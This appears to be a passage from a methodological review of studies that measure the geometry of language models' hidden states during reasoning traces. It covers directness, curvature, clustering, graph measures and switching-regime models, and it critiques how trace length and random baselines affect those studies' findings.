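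The wrong baseline can make noise look like a finding. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) takes 90 degrees as the random value for turns across layers and counts anything above 100 degrees as a strong reorientation. Applied to paths across tokens, that rule would count the 120-degree turns between independent points as strong reorientations. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) describes the angle between token steps as near chance in early layers and lowest in the middle ones. In early layers, where a state mostly reflects the current word, chance should be nearer 120 degrees than 90.

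The $T$ in all these formulas counts recorded steps, not tokens. A 4,000-token trace has a $T$ of about 400 if the researcher keeps every tenth token. This thinning roughly triples the directness of a random walk and multiplies that of scattered points by ten.

Real steps also vary in length. A baseline that allows for this is to keep the measured step vectors and reverse each one, or not, at random. No simulation is necessary, because the typical directness is

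$$D_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert v_t \rVert^2}}{\sum_t \lVert v_t \rVert}$$

For the earlier example, with steps of 3, 4 and 3, this gives 0.58, against a measured directness of 0.72. Shuffling the order of the steps would not work as an alternative, because the same steps add up to the same displacement in any order. *Directional Locomotion of C. elegans in the Absence of External Stimuli*, a study of how worms crawl, used a fuller version of this comparison with random paths. For each real track, it generated 100,000 synthetic ones with the same number of steps, drawing step sizes and turning angles from the real track, and counted how often a synthetic track got at least as far from its start as the real one.

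Plots of paths also need a baseline. Researchers often plot a path by projecting it onto its principal components, the few directions in which its points vary most. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) projected a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions this way. The projections were cosine waves, with half a wave on the first component and a full wave on the second, which together draw a U-shaped curve. If a plot of a model's reasoning shows a smooth arc, a random walk would produce one too.

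### Six pairs of models and three kinds of problem

Gjølbye and colleagues designed their comparison of reasoning and chat models around this problem of length. They matched each of six reasoning models with an instruction-tuned chat model of the same family and size. Four of the reasoning models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Three of these are based on Qwen, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and one is based on Llama, with 8 billion. The other two reasoning models are QwQ-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning. QwQ-32B and the largest R1-trained model are both matched with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the six pairs contain eleven distinct models.

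Each model attempted 500 problems in competitive programming, 500 in mathematics and 500 in Boolean satisfiability, the logic puzzles described earlier. The models generally made five attempts at each problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

To place the problems on one scale of difficulty, Gjølbye and colleagues used a Rasch model, a method from educational testing. It gives every model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and every problem $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and sets the chance of a correct answer to

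$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

In programming, for example, the 7-billion-parameter R1 model had an ability of −0.99 and its chat partner −3.28. Under the formula, the R1 model has about a 50% chance of solving a problem of difficulty −1, and the chat model about 9%. The estimates rest on results from 32 models, including the eleven under study. Leaving out any one model hardly changed the ranking of the problems by difficulty, with rank correlations of at least 0.99. Agreement with outside measures was only moderate, at 0.55 with the ratings of the programming problems, 0.42 with the levels of the mathematics problems and 0.56 with the number of conditions in the logic puzzles.

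They then removed the part of directness that length predicts. Separately for each model, layer and kind of problem, they fitted

$$D_i = \alpha + \beta \log N_i + e_i$$

where $N_i$ is the length of the trace. The remainder $e_i$ is positive if the path is more direct than its length predicts. The corrected result is the rank correlation between these remainders and difficulty, which depends only on how the two sets of values order the problems.

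Comparing each path with a random walk of the same length can reverse a finding. Suppose an easy problem gives a path of 100 steps with a directness of 0.12, and a hard one gives a path of 400 steps with a directness of 0.08. The hard problem's path is less direct before the correction. Random walks of those lengths would have a directness of 0.10 and 0.05, so the easy path exceeds its baseline by 20% and the hard path by 60%.

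### How the correction reversed the result

In programming, the median correlation between difficulty and directness in the reasoning models was −0.73 before correction for trace length, so harder problems seemed to produce much less direct paths. After correction, the median was +0.41, and the correlation had changed sign in all six models. For the chat models, the corrected correlation was near zero, at −0.04.

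| Corrected correlation with difficulty (median) | Programming | Mathematics | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness, reasoning models | +0.41 | +0.05 | +0.26 |
| Directness, chat models | −0.04 | −0.11 | +0.24 |
| Curvature variability, reasoning models | −0.52 | small | −0.07 |
| Curvature variability, chat models | −0.02 | small | −0.07 |

Curvature variability is the standard deviation of Menger curvature along a path. The −0.52 means that on harder programming problems the reasoning models' paths bent more evenly, though not necessarily less, than their length predicts.

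Measures of how many dimensions a path occupies also need the correction. One of them counts the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variation among a path's points, and a path with more points can have more components. In programming, the correction reduced this count's median correlation with difficulty in the reasoning models from +0.65 to +0.18.

The clearest contrast in programming comes from pairs of reasoning models that share a chat partner. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model and QwQ-32B were trained differently, yet their corrected correlations were almost identical, at +0.40 and +0.41, while the correlation for their shared chat model was −0.14. The contrast also held across layers, with results ranging from +0.26 to +0.48 for the six reasoning models taken together and from −0.14 to +0.08 for their chat partners. When Gjølbye and colleagues shuffled the difficulties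 among the problems, correlations as strong as those of the reasoning models were rare.

### What this says about reasoning training

If reasoning training only taught models to write for longer, models with and without it should look alike after correcting for length. They still clearly differ in programming, but only there, which is evidence that something besides length differs in their paths on programming problems. In satisfiability, both kinds of model take more direct paths on harder puzzles, so reasoning training can't be the cause of that pattern. In mathematics, neither kind shows much of a pattern.

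Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that hard programming problems call for more choosing, revising and checking of strategies over a long trace. Their ability estimates suggest another possible reason. On the Rasch scale, the reasoning models were 2.3 to 3.9 points ahead of their paired chat models in programming and at most about 1 point ahead in satisfiability. In mathematics, the chat model was slightly ahead in four of the six pairs. The paths differ most where the models' abilities differ most. Perhaps a model's path changes with difficulty only if the model can make progress on hard problems, which the chat models mostly couldn't do in programming.

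Separating correct from incorrect traces partly answers this. Among correct programming traces, the median correlation was +0.40 for reasoning models and −0.11 for chat models, so the gap is not just due to chat models failing. But each chat model had correct traces for only 52 to 183 problems, compared with 257 to 362 for each reasoning model, and those problems were presumably among the easier ones. Among incorrect traces, the reasoning models' median fell to +0.10. The result was less clear for satisfiability, where correct traces showed a gap (+0.51 for reasoning models and +0.23 for chat models) that did not show in the combined figures.

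Comparing traces of equal length can also be misleading, because a 10,000-token trace is unusual for an easy problem but may be normal for a hard one. On the easy problem, the model may have got stuck and repeated itself. The hard problem's path could then be more direct only because an ordinary run is being compared with a bad one. The correction for length can't remove this problem, which could affect reasoning models more if their traces vary more in length. When the same behaviour makes a trace both longer and less direct, removing the effect of length also removes some of that behaviour's effect on directness.

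In programming, the corrected correlation was already present in the first tenth of the trace. It changed by less than 0.05 from there to the end in all six reasoning models, so checks near the end of a trace can't be its source. In mathematics, the correlation grew gradually in three of the six models.

Gjølbye and colleagues then asked whether the reasoning models simply hold clearer information about difficulty. They trained linear probes to predict difficulty from the state at the last token of the prompt. On programming problems, the probes did about equally well on reasoning and chat models, with neither kind consistently ahead. During generation, the probes did worse on the reasoning models than on the paired chat models. The gap in directness therefore does not arise because difficulty is easier to read from the reasoning models' states, at least with a linear probe.

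They also took the recorded states of the 7-billion-parameter R1 model and erased the directions that predicted difficulty. In programming, three rounds of erasure cut the share of variation in difficulty that a probe could predict from 21.5% to 1.2%, while the corrected correlation only went from 0.4829 to 0.4828. They take this as evidence that the readable information about difficulty plays no part in the effect. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the model's states have 3,584 dimensions, and removing three of them will barely change any distance between states unless those three carry much of the movement. Erasing directions from recorded states also doesn't change anything the model did while generating them.

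By majority vote, three small language models labelled each sentence in the programming traces with one of six behaviours, such as changing strategy, expressing doubt or verifying. In the four R1-trained models, the rates of changing strategy and of expressing doubt statistically accounted for most or all of the link between difficulty and corrected directness. In the 7-billion-parameter model, changing strategy accounted for 82% and expressing doubt for 98%. These percentages overlap, and some in other models exceed 100%, so they are not shares of a whole. In QwQ-32B the same two rates accounted for much less, 28% and 12%, and in Phi-4-Reasoning the main correlate was verification, at 85%. The pattern may therefore be more typical of R1-trained models than of reasoning models in general.

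Changing strategy goes with a more direct path, which seems odd, but the random baselines offer a possible explanation. When a model keeps retrying one approach, its hidden states may hover around a centre, where directness falls as $1/T$, whereas when it moves to a new approach they may drift away from their starting point, where directness falls more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The evidence for this within single traces is weak. In windows of 100 tokens, directness differed between stretches with many and few changes of strategy in five of seven models, and the differences were small.

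### How far the result depends on the form of the correction

A straight line in $\log N$ is only one way to predict directness from length, and neither random baseline follows it. The random walk follows $N^{-1/2}$. Taking the logarithm of directness as well turns both baselines into straight lines, with a slope of −1/2 for the random walk and −1 for the other. A poorly fitting curve can create a false result. If directness falls as $N^{-1/2}$, a straight line in $\log N$ passes below the data at both ends, so the longest traces, which are mostly for the hardest problems, appear more direct than expected.

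Gjølbye and colleagues tried four corrections: the original one, one with $N^{-1/2}$, one with logarithms on both sides, and one that compared traces within bins of similar length. They report that the gap in directness between reasoning and chat models in programming remained under all four, though its size varied. The original correction and the $N^{-1/2}$ version ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, which makes the false result just described less likely. But the original ranking was uncorrelated with the ranking from the double-logarithm version (−0.003) and negatively correlated with the one from the binned comparison (−0.62). Because the rankings depend so much on the correction, they are weak evidence about which models have more direct paths.

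The paper recommends curvature variability as the steadier measure because its rankings agreed better across corrections, but the strength of the effect still varied. For reasoning models in programming, the medians were −0.50, −0.46, −0.25 and −0.02, in the order the paper lists the corrections. The effect nearly disappeared within bins of similar length. Some of that drop is expected, since problems that take similar numbers of tokens also differ less in difficulty. But curvature variability also kept a moderate negative relationship with length after the original correction, which could account for part of the −0.52.

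### A procedure for other studies

A study that compares the shapes of paths can guard against most of these problems with a few extra calculations.

1. Compute both random baselines for the number of steps actually recorded, and give them next to the measured directness and cosine.
2. Report raw and corrected values together. Where the correction changes the sign, as it did in programming, the conclusion depends on the correction and readers need to know that.
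3. Fit several corrections, including one with logarithms on both sides, and fit them separately for each model, layer and kind of problem. If the result holds under only one of them, it is a result about that curve.
4. Match by length. This can mean comparing traces within narrow bins or cutting every trace to the same number of tokens, say the first 2,000. Cutting every trace to its first tenth doesn't work, because a tenth of a long trace is still longer than a tenth of a short one. Cutting to a fixed length has a cost of its own, since it discards the late parts of long traces and excludes short traces altogether.
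5. Check what dependence on length remains. After a straight-line fit, the ordinary correlation between the remainders and $\log N$ is zero by construction, so it proves nothing. A plot of the remainders against length, or their average in each length bin, will show a leftover curve.

Classifiers that combine many measurements need the same checks, especially if length is one of their inputs, as in *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026). The simplest test of a score meant to predict correctness is whether it does so better than the token count does.

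## Grouping the states of a trace into clusters

Length, directness and curvature describe the shape of a path but not where its points lie. A model's hidden states might lie in one region of the space while it sets out a problem and in another while it checks a sum, and paths of different shapes could pass through the same regions. Researchers look for such regions either by training a probe on labeled states or by clustering the states without labels.

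### Probes and k-means

A researcher who already has labels, such as the number of the step that follows each state, can train a probe to predict them. If the probe does well on new traces, flat boundaries separate the labelled states. The states may still not form separate clumps, because a probe could accurately split a continuous band of states into an early half and a late half. A probe also can't find groups that nobody has labelled.

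The k-means method needs no labels. The researcher chooses the number of groups, K, and the software places K centres among the states. It assigns each state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned states, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. K-means can find groups that nobody expected, but it returns K groups even when the states don't form separate clusters.

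The silhouette score measures how separate the groups are. For state $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and an average near 0 means the groups are barely separated. If a state is on average 1 unit from the other states in its own group and 2 units from those in the nearest other group, its score is 0.5.

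Even a high silhouette score doesn't show what the clusters represent. Zhou and colleagues found that a state's position depends mostly on the language of the text, so k-means on traces in several languages would probably group the states by language before any feature of the reasoning.

### Why a t-SNE plot is not enough

Papers often illustrate clusters with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a flat page. For each point $x_i$, it converts distances into the probability that another point $x_j$ is a neighbour:

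$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_j - x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_k - x_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

t-SNE then arranges the points on the page so that their neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that strongly separated clusters and barely separated ones can produce the same plot. This is because adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction that defines each neighbour probability by the same factor, which cancels and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

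For example, suppose points are 1 unit from members of their own group and 2 units from members of the other, which gives a silhouette of 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.20 and cuts the silhouette to 0.015, yet t-SNE can still draw the same two clusters. This can happen with hidden states because independent noise across thousands of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance.

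The plot can also hide clusters. When Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the centre of a dataset with two real clusters, the clusters disappeared from the plot. Earlier proofs guarantee that sufficiently well-separated clusters appear as separate groups, so a plot is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but testing it requires the original distances or a probe on held-out data.

### The states before each numbered step

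Sun and colleagues used t-SNE for illustration and probes for measurement. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, trained only to predict text; the instruction-tuned chat model; and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. All three solved school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset, always outputting the most probable next token. The prompt asked for numbered steps ("Step 1:" and so on) and a marker such as "####" before the final answer.

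Sun and colleagues recorded the state just before each step marker and the state just before the answer marker. For every layer and every step number, they trained a separate linear probe to tell the states before that step from all the others. They trained each probe on 80% of the states and tested it on the remaining 20%.

Accuracy for Step 1 was above 0.99 at every layer in all three models, and Step 2 reached that level by layer 2. Later steps took more layers to reach high accuracy. For Step 5, accuracy at layer 0 ranged from 0.58 in the base model to 0.77 in the R1-trained model, and it passed 0.90 only after layer 6. In the deeper layers, accuracy for Steps 3 to 5 was nearly perfect in the base and chat models and somewhat lower in the R1-trained model.

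Step 1 is trivial to detect because the prompt ends with "Solution:". The token before "Step 1" is therefore presumably the end of the prompt in most problems, and a probe can recognize it before any reasoning has happened. The preceding token may also explain the results for the answer marker, where accuracy at layer 0 was 0.99 in the R1-trained model, 0.93 in the base model and 0.80 in the chat model. Sun and colleagues interpret this as evidence that reasoning training brings the model into a "termination" region at an earlier layer. But the model has done almost no computation by layer 0, so the R1-trained model may just tend to write a distinctive token before the marker.

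They also trained probes on one model and applied them to another. At the best layer, accuracy was above 0.90 for nearly every pair. The table gives the average over all layers.

| Trained on → tested on | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Answer marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat → base | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chat → R1-trained | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
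| R1-trained → base | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| R1-trained → chat | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Base → chat | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Base → R1-trained | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Only 17 of these 36 averages exceed 0.90, although Sun and colleagues write that these also mostly do. None of the 17 are for Step 4 or Step 5.

To test whether the regions depend on the required format, they asked the chat model only to think step by step, then applied the original probes to the new answers. Best-layer accuracy was 0.93 for Step 1, between 0.83 and 0.88 for Steps 2 to 5, and 0.92 for the answer. Accuracy was similar on answers without any "Step" markers. Probes trained on randomly shuffled step labels averaged only 0.59.

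The shuffled-label control is too easy to beat. The chat model averaged 4.5 steps in the required format, so each question supplied about 5.5 states, including the one before the answer, and only one of those immediately precedes Step 2. Always predicting "no" would therefore be right about 82% of the time. For Step 5 the figure is at least 90%, because the median solution had four steps and at most half of the solutions reached a fifth. Shuffled-label probes score lower because Sun and colleagues gave the rarer class extra weight in training, which makes a probe with no signal to learn from predict "yes" far too often.

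The near-perfect results in the required format are well above the higher bar. If the free-format answers have similar proportions of steps, their accuracies of 0.83 to 0.88 don't convincingly exceed it, and neither do the averaged transfer results for Steps 4 and 5. The probes may still have learned something that AUROC would show, since a probe can rank states well and still label too many of them "yes".

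### Progress through the reasoning or position in the text

Sun and colleagues argue that the regions reflect progress in the reasoning, because all the steps would share one region if the states encoded only that a step marker was coming. This rules out a simple format cue, but the regions could still reflect a running count. A model about to write "Step 4" can work out the number from "Step 3" earlier in the text, and it would need the same count to write a numbered recipe.

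They also note that the three models write solutions of different lengths, with medians of 4 steps for the chat model, 6 for the base model and 5 for the R1-trained model. They conclude that the geometry follows progress rather than absolute step position because the probes still transfer, but the evidence seems to favour the opposite conclusion. The state before Step 3 comes halfway through a four-step solution but only a third of the way through a six-step one, so a probe that measured the share of work done should make errors when moved between models, while one that read the step number should still work.

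The answer marker is better evidence of progress because a step count can't identify it. It can follow Step 4 in one solution and Step 7 in another. But the wording of a final step, such as "so she has 18 left in total", could be enough to identify it.

In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) predicted progress directly by dividing each trace into ten equal parts and training a linear probe to identify which part a token came from. On traces of up to 16,000 tokens, the best probes were right 30% to 36% of the time in three small reasoning models, compared with 10% for guessing. In the largest, Qwen3-4B, the best probe was off by about one part on average.

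Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues held back longer traces as a separate test. On these, the same kind of probe's score fell from 36% to 21% in Qwen3-4B and from 31% to 13% in DeepScaleR-1.5B. A probe that tracked only progress through the trace should have done better, because a state halfway through a 20,000-token trace is still at the midpoint. The researchers warn that their labels partly reflect token position and expected length.

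A cleaner test of the step regions would hold the step number fixed. If a probe could distinguish Step 3 of a four-step solution from Step 3 of an eight-step one after the same amount of text, neither step number nor text length could explain the result. Numbered lists that involve no reasoning would be a second control.

### Turning clusters into a graph

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, used k-means to convert each trace into a graph:

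1. Represent each reasoning step by its hidden states.
2. Sort the steps into K = 200 clusters with k-means. Each cluster becomes a node.
3. Replace each step in a trace with its cluster, and link the nodes in the order in which the trace visits them.
4. Measure the resulting graph.

Suppose that in the fence-post trace the set-up falls in cluster A, the attempt and the correction in B, and the "Wait" sentence and the check in C. The trace then visits the clusters in the order A, B, C, B, C. It contains cycles because it returns once to B and once to C. The diameter is the longest of the shortest routes between any two nodes. If each link counts as 1, the diameter here is 2, because the only way from A to C is through B.

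The small-world index compares the graph with a random one of the same size:

$$S = \frac{C / C_{\text{random}}}{L / L_{\text{random}}}$$

$C$ is the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a node are also linked to each other, and $L$ is the average length of the shortest route between two nodes. A high index means tight local groups with short routes between them. The index is zero in the example because nodes A and C have no direct link, so the graph has no triangle.

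*Topology of Reasoning* mainly compares R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on R1's traces, with its base model on problems from GSM8K, the harder MATH500 set, and AIME 2024. The R1-trained model's graphs had significantly more cycles (about five per sample), much larger diameters, and a small-world index about six times as high.

The paper's definition of cycles differs from its code. The definition uses the largest count over all nodes, but the code in the appendix counts only returns to the first node that repeats. The two methods would give very different values for a trace that revisits an early cluster once and a later one ten times.

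### How much longer traces would explain

Gjølbye and colleagues found that trace length affects directness, and it may also affect graph measures. Minegishi and colleagues do not correct their measures for length or report how many steps each model wrote.

A random baseline shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each step lands in one of the 200 clusters at random, with equal chances. The most-visited cluster then gets about 0.7 return visits on average in a 20-step trace. In a 300-step trace, which is about 5,000 tokens if steps average 17 tokens, it gets about 4.8, close to the five cycles reported for the R1-trained model. The code counts only returns to the first repeated cluster, which gives about 0.6 for 20 steps and 2.4 for 300. Real clusters differ in size, which would raise chance returns further.

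The models' cycles may not be accidental, but a count of five isn't by itself evidence of deliberate reconsideration. The count also depends on K, the number of clusters. With 2,000 clusters instead of 200, the random 300-step trace would return to its most-visited cluster only about 1.7 times.

The small-world index also tends to grow with the graph. In a random graph with $n$ nodes and an average of $k$ links per node, $C_{\text{random}}$ is about $k/n$, so if $C$ and $k$ stay the same, doubling the number of nodes doubles $C/C_{\text{random}}$. The graphs of very short traces often have no triangles, which makes their index zero.

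Diameter is harder to predict. A path that never returns to a cluster has a diameter of one less than its number of steps, so at first diameter grows with length. But each return creates a shortcut, and with enough random returns the diameter shrinks. The R1-trained model's larger diameters are therefore harder to explain by random visits alone. Longer traces could still produce them if the path drifts slowly from one cluster to nearby ones.

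A direct check would be to cut both models' traces to the same number of steps and rebuild the graphs. A later graph study, *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025), takes two other useful precautions. It uses one set of clusters for the responses of all the models it compares, so that a node means the same thing for each model. It also repeats the construction with 1,000 and 3,000 clusters instead of 2,000, with a different distance measure, and with a different text encoder. However, it clusters embeddings of finished sentences rather than the models' hidden states.

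Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, also used sentence embeddings to test whether graph measures track the quality of reasoning. They scored how closely traces from eight models matched expert solutions to 180 AIME problems. Six graph measures, including loops, diameter and the small-world index, explained an average of 6.4% of the variation in this score. With 180 problems, six random predictors would explain about 3.4% by chance. This gives little reason to treat a graph with more loops or a larger diameter as a sign of better reasoning, though a good solution can differ from the expert's, and the result may not carry over to graphs built from hidden states.

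### Clusters and dimensions in four subjects

Anderson compared Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 70B in law, science, programming and mathematics to see whether clusters change as models grow. The silhouette score, which measures how distinct the clusters are, rose from 0.13 to 0.42 in programming and from 0.07 to 0.26 in law, but stayed low in science and mathematics. In programming, the best number of clusters also rose from two to five, which Anderson takes as a sign of separate problem-solving strategies.

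Anderson also counted the principal components needed to capture 95% of the variation among states, both across all the problems in a subject and within each trace, and reported the ratio of these two effective dimensions. The last column of the table shows the within-trace dimension that these figures imply.

| Subject and model | Problems | Dimension across problems | Ratio | Implied dimension within a trace |
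|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, 8B | 5,000 | 501 | 9.82 | 51 |
| Law, 70B | 5,000 | 274 | 0.98 | 280 |
| Science, 8B | 500 | 237 | 4.65 | 51 |
| Science, 70B | 500 | 235 | 1.03 | 228 |
| Programming, 8B | 164 | 115 | 1.12 | 103 |
| Programming, 70B | 164 | 92 | 1.10 | 84 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 7,473 | 501 | 9.82 | 51 |
| Mathematics, 70B | 7,473 | 501 | 9.82 | 51 |

Anderson describes the fall in dimension from 501 to 274 in law as "crystallization" and the unchanged 501 in mathematics as invariance to scale. But the value 501 appears three times and 51 four times, which suggests that the software stopped at 500 components across problems and, in some runs, at 50 within a trace. If so, 501 means only "more than 500". The drop in law could still be real, but the dimension in mathematics could have changed a great deal while the reported value stayed at 501.

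The ratios are even less reliable. Anderson interprets the drop in the ratio for law as the "untangling" of a folded surface. But the ratio for science also drops, from 4.65 to 1.03, while the dimension across problems barely changes. Almost all of that drop comes from the within-trace dimension rising from 51 to 228, which would happen if the limit had applied to only one of the two runs.

Sample size may also explain part of programming's compactness, because the states of 164 problems can't span more than 163 dimensions. Drawing the same number of problems from each subject would control for this.

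The clusters and the dimension across problems are also weaker evidence about reasoning than the paper suggests, because Anderson computed both from the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The five programming clusters therefore group 164 task descriptions, and they might reflect whether a task involves strings or numbers just as easily as whether it calls for recursion or iteration. To find strategies, a researcher would have to cluster states from inside the traces and then read the passages in each cluster.

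## Dividing a trace into phases such as exploration and verification

A cluster can collect sentences from anywhere in a trace, but a phase is a stretch of successive sentences in which the model does one kind of work. To find phases, a researcher therefore has to take the order of the sentences into account. Studies use "phase" and similar words for three different things:

- A label that a person, or a language model acting as judge, gives to a sentence after reading it. In the fence-post trace, a reader would label the sentence about the 10-metre fence as verification.
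- A regime, which is a set of sentences over which the hidden state moves according to the same rule. Software infers regimes from the path without reading the text.
- A position, such as the first or last third of the trace.

The three overlap because models usually set up a problem early and check the answer late. A regime that comes late in most traces will therefore match the label "verification" fairly often, even if it has nothing to do with checking.

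### How a switching model finds regimes

Most studies that infer regimes use a switching model. The model has three components, which together describe the path of $z_t$, the hidden state at the end of sentence $t$, usually compressed to a few dozen numbers or fewer.

1. Each sentence has an unobserved label $s_t$, which is one of $K$ regimes.
2. Each regime has a linear rule of motion, $z_{t+1} = A_k z_t + b_k + \text{noise}$.
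3. A table gives the probability $T_{ij}$ that a sentence in regime $i$ is followed by one in regime $j$.

If the state were a single number $z$ instead of a vector, one regime might replace $z$ with $0.5z + 5$ at each step. Starting from 0, the state would move to 5, 7.5 and 8.75 and settle towards 10. Another regime might replace $z$ with $z + 2$, which would take the state from 0 to 2, 4 and 6 and keep it growing. If a path drifts for a while and then settles, these two regimes together would fit it better than any single linear rule.

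Nobody knows the labels or the rules in advance, so the software estimates them in turns, a method called expectation-maximization. It starts with a guess at the rules and the table. It then makes a forward and a backward pass through each trace to compute the probability that each sentence belongs to each regime, given the whole trace. It refits the rules and the table using these probabilities as weights, so a sentence with an 80% chance of being in regime 1 counts 0.8 towards that regime's rule. The software repeats both steps until the fit stops improving, or for a fixed number of rounds. Like k-means, it always returns the number of regimes the researcher chose, and a different starting guess can lead to a different answer.

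### What a transition table implies

Suppose a fitted model has two regimes that a researcher has named exploring and verifying.

| From | To exploring | To verifying |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Verifying | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the chance of staying in a regime from one sentence to the next is $p$, the regime lasts $1/(1-p)$ sentences on average. With $p = 0.9$ for exploring and $p = 0.7$ for verifying, exploring lasts 10 sentences on average and verifying about 3.3, so 75% of sentences are exploration in the long run. The persistence, or share of sentences followed by another in the same regime, is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85.

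A persistence of 0.78, meaning that neighbouring sentences fall in the same regime 78% of the time, should be compared with the rate expected by chance. If each sentence were independently exploring with probability 0.75 and verifying with probability 0.25, neighbouring sentences would still match 62.5% of the time. With $K$ equally common regimes, the chance rate is $1/K$, so 0.78 is further above chance with six regimes than with three.

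Using the table also means assuming that the chance of leaving a regime is the same at every sentence. The most likely length of a regime is then always one sentence, which poorly describes checks that usually take four or five.

### Four regimes in ordinary language models

Carson and Reisizadeh fitted a switching model to about 40,000 moves between sentences. They first reduced the final-layer states to 40 principal components, which kept about half of the variation. When they fitted a single linear rule, its errors fell into several clumps, which suggested that the moves followed more than one rule. Two standard criteria for choosing the number of regimes pointed to four.

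On held-out traces, the four-regime model explained about 68% of the variation in the next state ($R^2 \approx 0.68$), compared with 51% for the single linear rule. In a separate comparison of model variants, the full model reached an $R^2$ of 0.74, and a version with one regime in the same 40 dimensions reached 0.58. Removing each rule's dependence on the current state, so that a regime only added a constant push, lowered the full model's $R^2$ to 0.35. The current state therefore matters more than the regime for predicting the next state.

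The four regimes are weak evidence about phases of reasoning. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest names such as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis and failure loops, but these names are interpretations of the clumps. None of the eight models is a reasoning model, and the roughly 9,800 traces have only about four moves each, which leaves little room for a model to explore, verify and return.

Their second experiment tied the regimes to a separate measure of the model's belief. They inserted misleading prompts into about 3,000 reasoning traces from two models, each trace roughly 50 sentences long, and after each sentence asked the model whether a false claim was true. The answers were mostly near 0 or near 1, so they used three regimes for rejecting the claim, wavering and accepting it. The switching model predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama-2-70B would end up accepting the claim, compared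 with 68% for a small neural network and 55% for a linear model. The separate measure gives these regimes a clearer meaning, but they describe changes of belief under pressure, not kinds of reasoning.

### Comparing reasoning models with their base models

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reasoning training changes the regimes. It compares four reasoning models with their base models. Three of the reasoning models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the fourth was QwQ-32B. The problems came from three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP) and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects.

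They took the hidden state at the last token of each sentence and compressed it with CEBRA, a method developed for recordings of brain activity. It trains a small network, the encoder, to give similar outputs for chosen pairs of inputs. Here each pair consisted of neighbouring sentences from the same trace. For a sentence's encoded state $z$, its partner $z^+$ and a set of contrasting states $z^-$ from distant sentences or other problems, training minimizes

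$$-\log \frac{e^{z \cdot z^+/\tau}}{e^{z \cdot z^+/\tau} + \sum e^{z \cdot z^-/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar states. The loss is small when neighbours lie close together and the contrasting states lie far away.

Harrasse and colleagues then fitted switching models to the encoded paths and reported four measures, with these values for the two-regime table above:

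- Persistence, which is 0.85.
- The effective number of regimes, which allows for regimes that the model rarely uses. It is the exponential of the entropy of their shares, here 1.75.
- The distance from random switching. For each row of the table, this is half the sum of the absolute differences from equal probabilities. The rows give 0.4 and 0.2, for an average of 0.3.
- The spectral gap, which measures how quickly the current regime stops being informative about later ones. It is 1 minus the size of the table's second-largest eigenvalue, here 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Slow switching gives a small gap.

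| Base → reasoning model | Effective regimes | Persistence | Distance from random switching | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

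Persistence rose clearly in Llama-8B but barely changed in the two smaller Qwen pairs. Harrasse and colleagues therefore put more weight on the distance from random switching, which rose in all four pairs. They interpret this rise as a more differentiated transition structure.

But this distance is almost equal to persistence above chance. With $K$ regimes, if staying is more likely than $1/K$ and every other move is less likely than $1/K$, a row's distance equals its staying probability minus $1/K$. Persistence minus 1 over the effective number of regimes matches all eight distances in the table to within 0.02. For Qwen-14B, it gives 0.45 and 0.60, and the reported distances are 0.43 and 0.58. We can therefore learn little from the consistent rise about which regime follows which. The rise comes from higher persistence in Llama-8B and from the larger number of regimes in the two smaller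 Qwen pairs.

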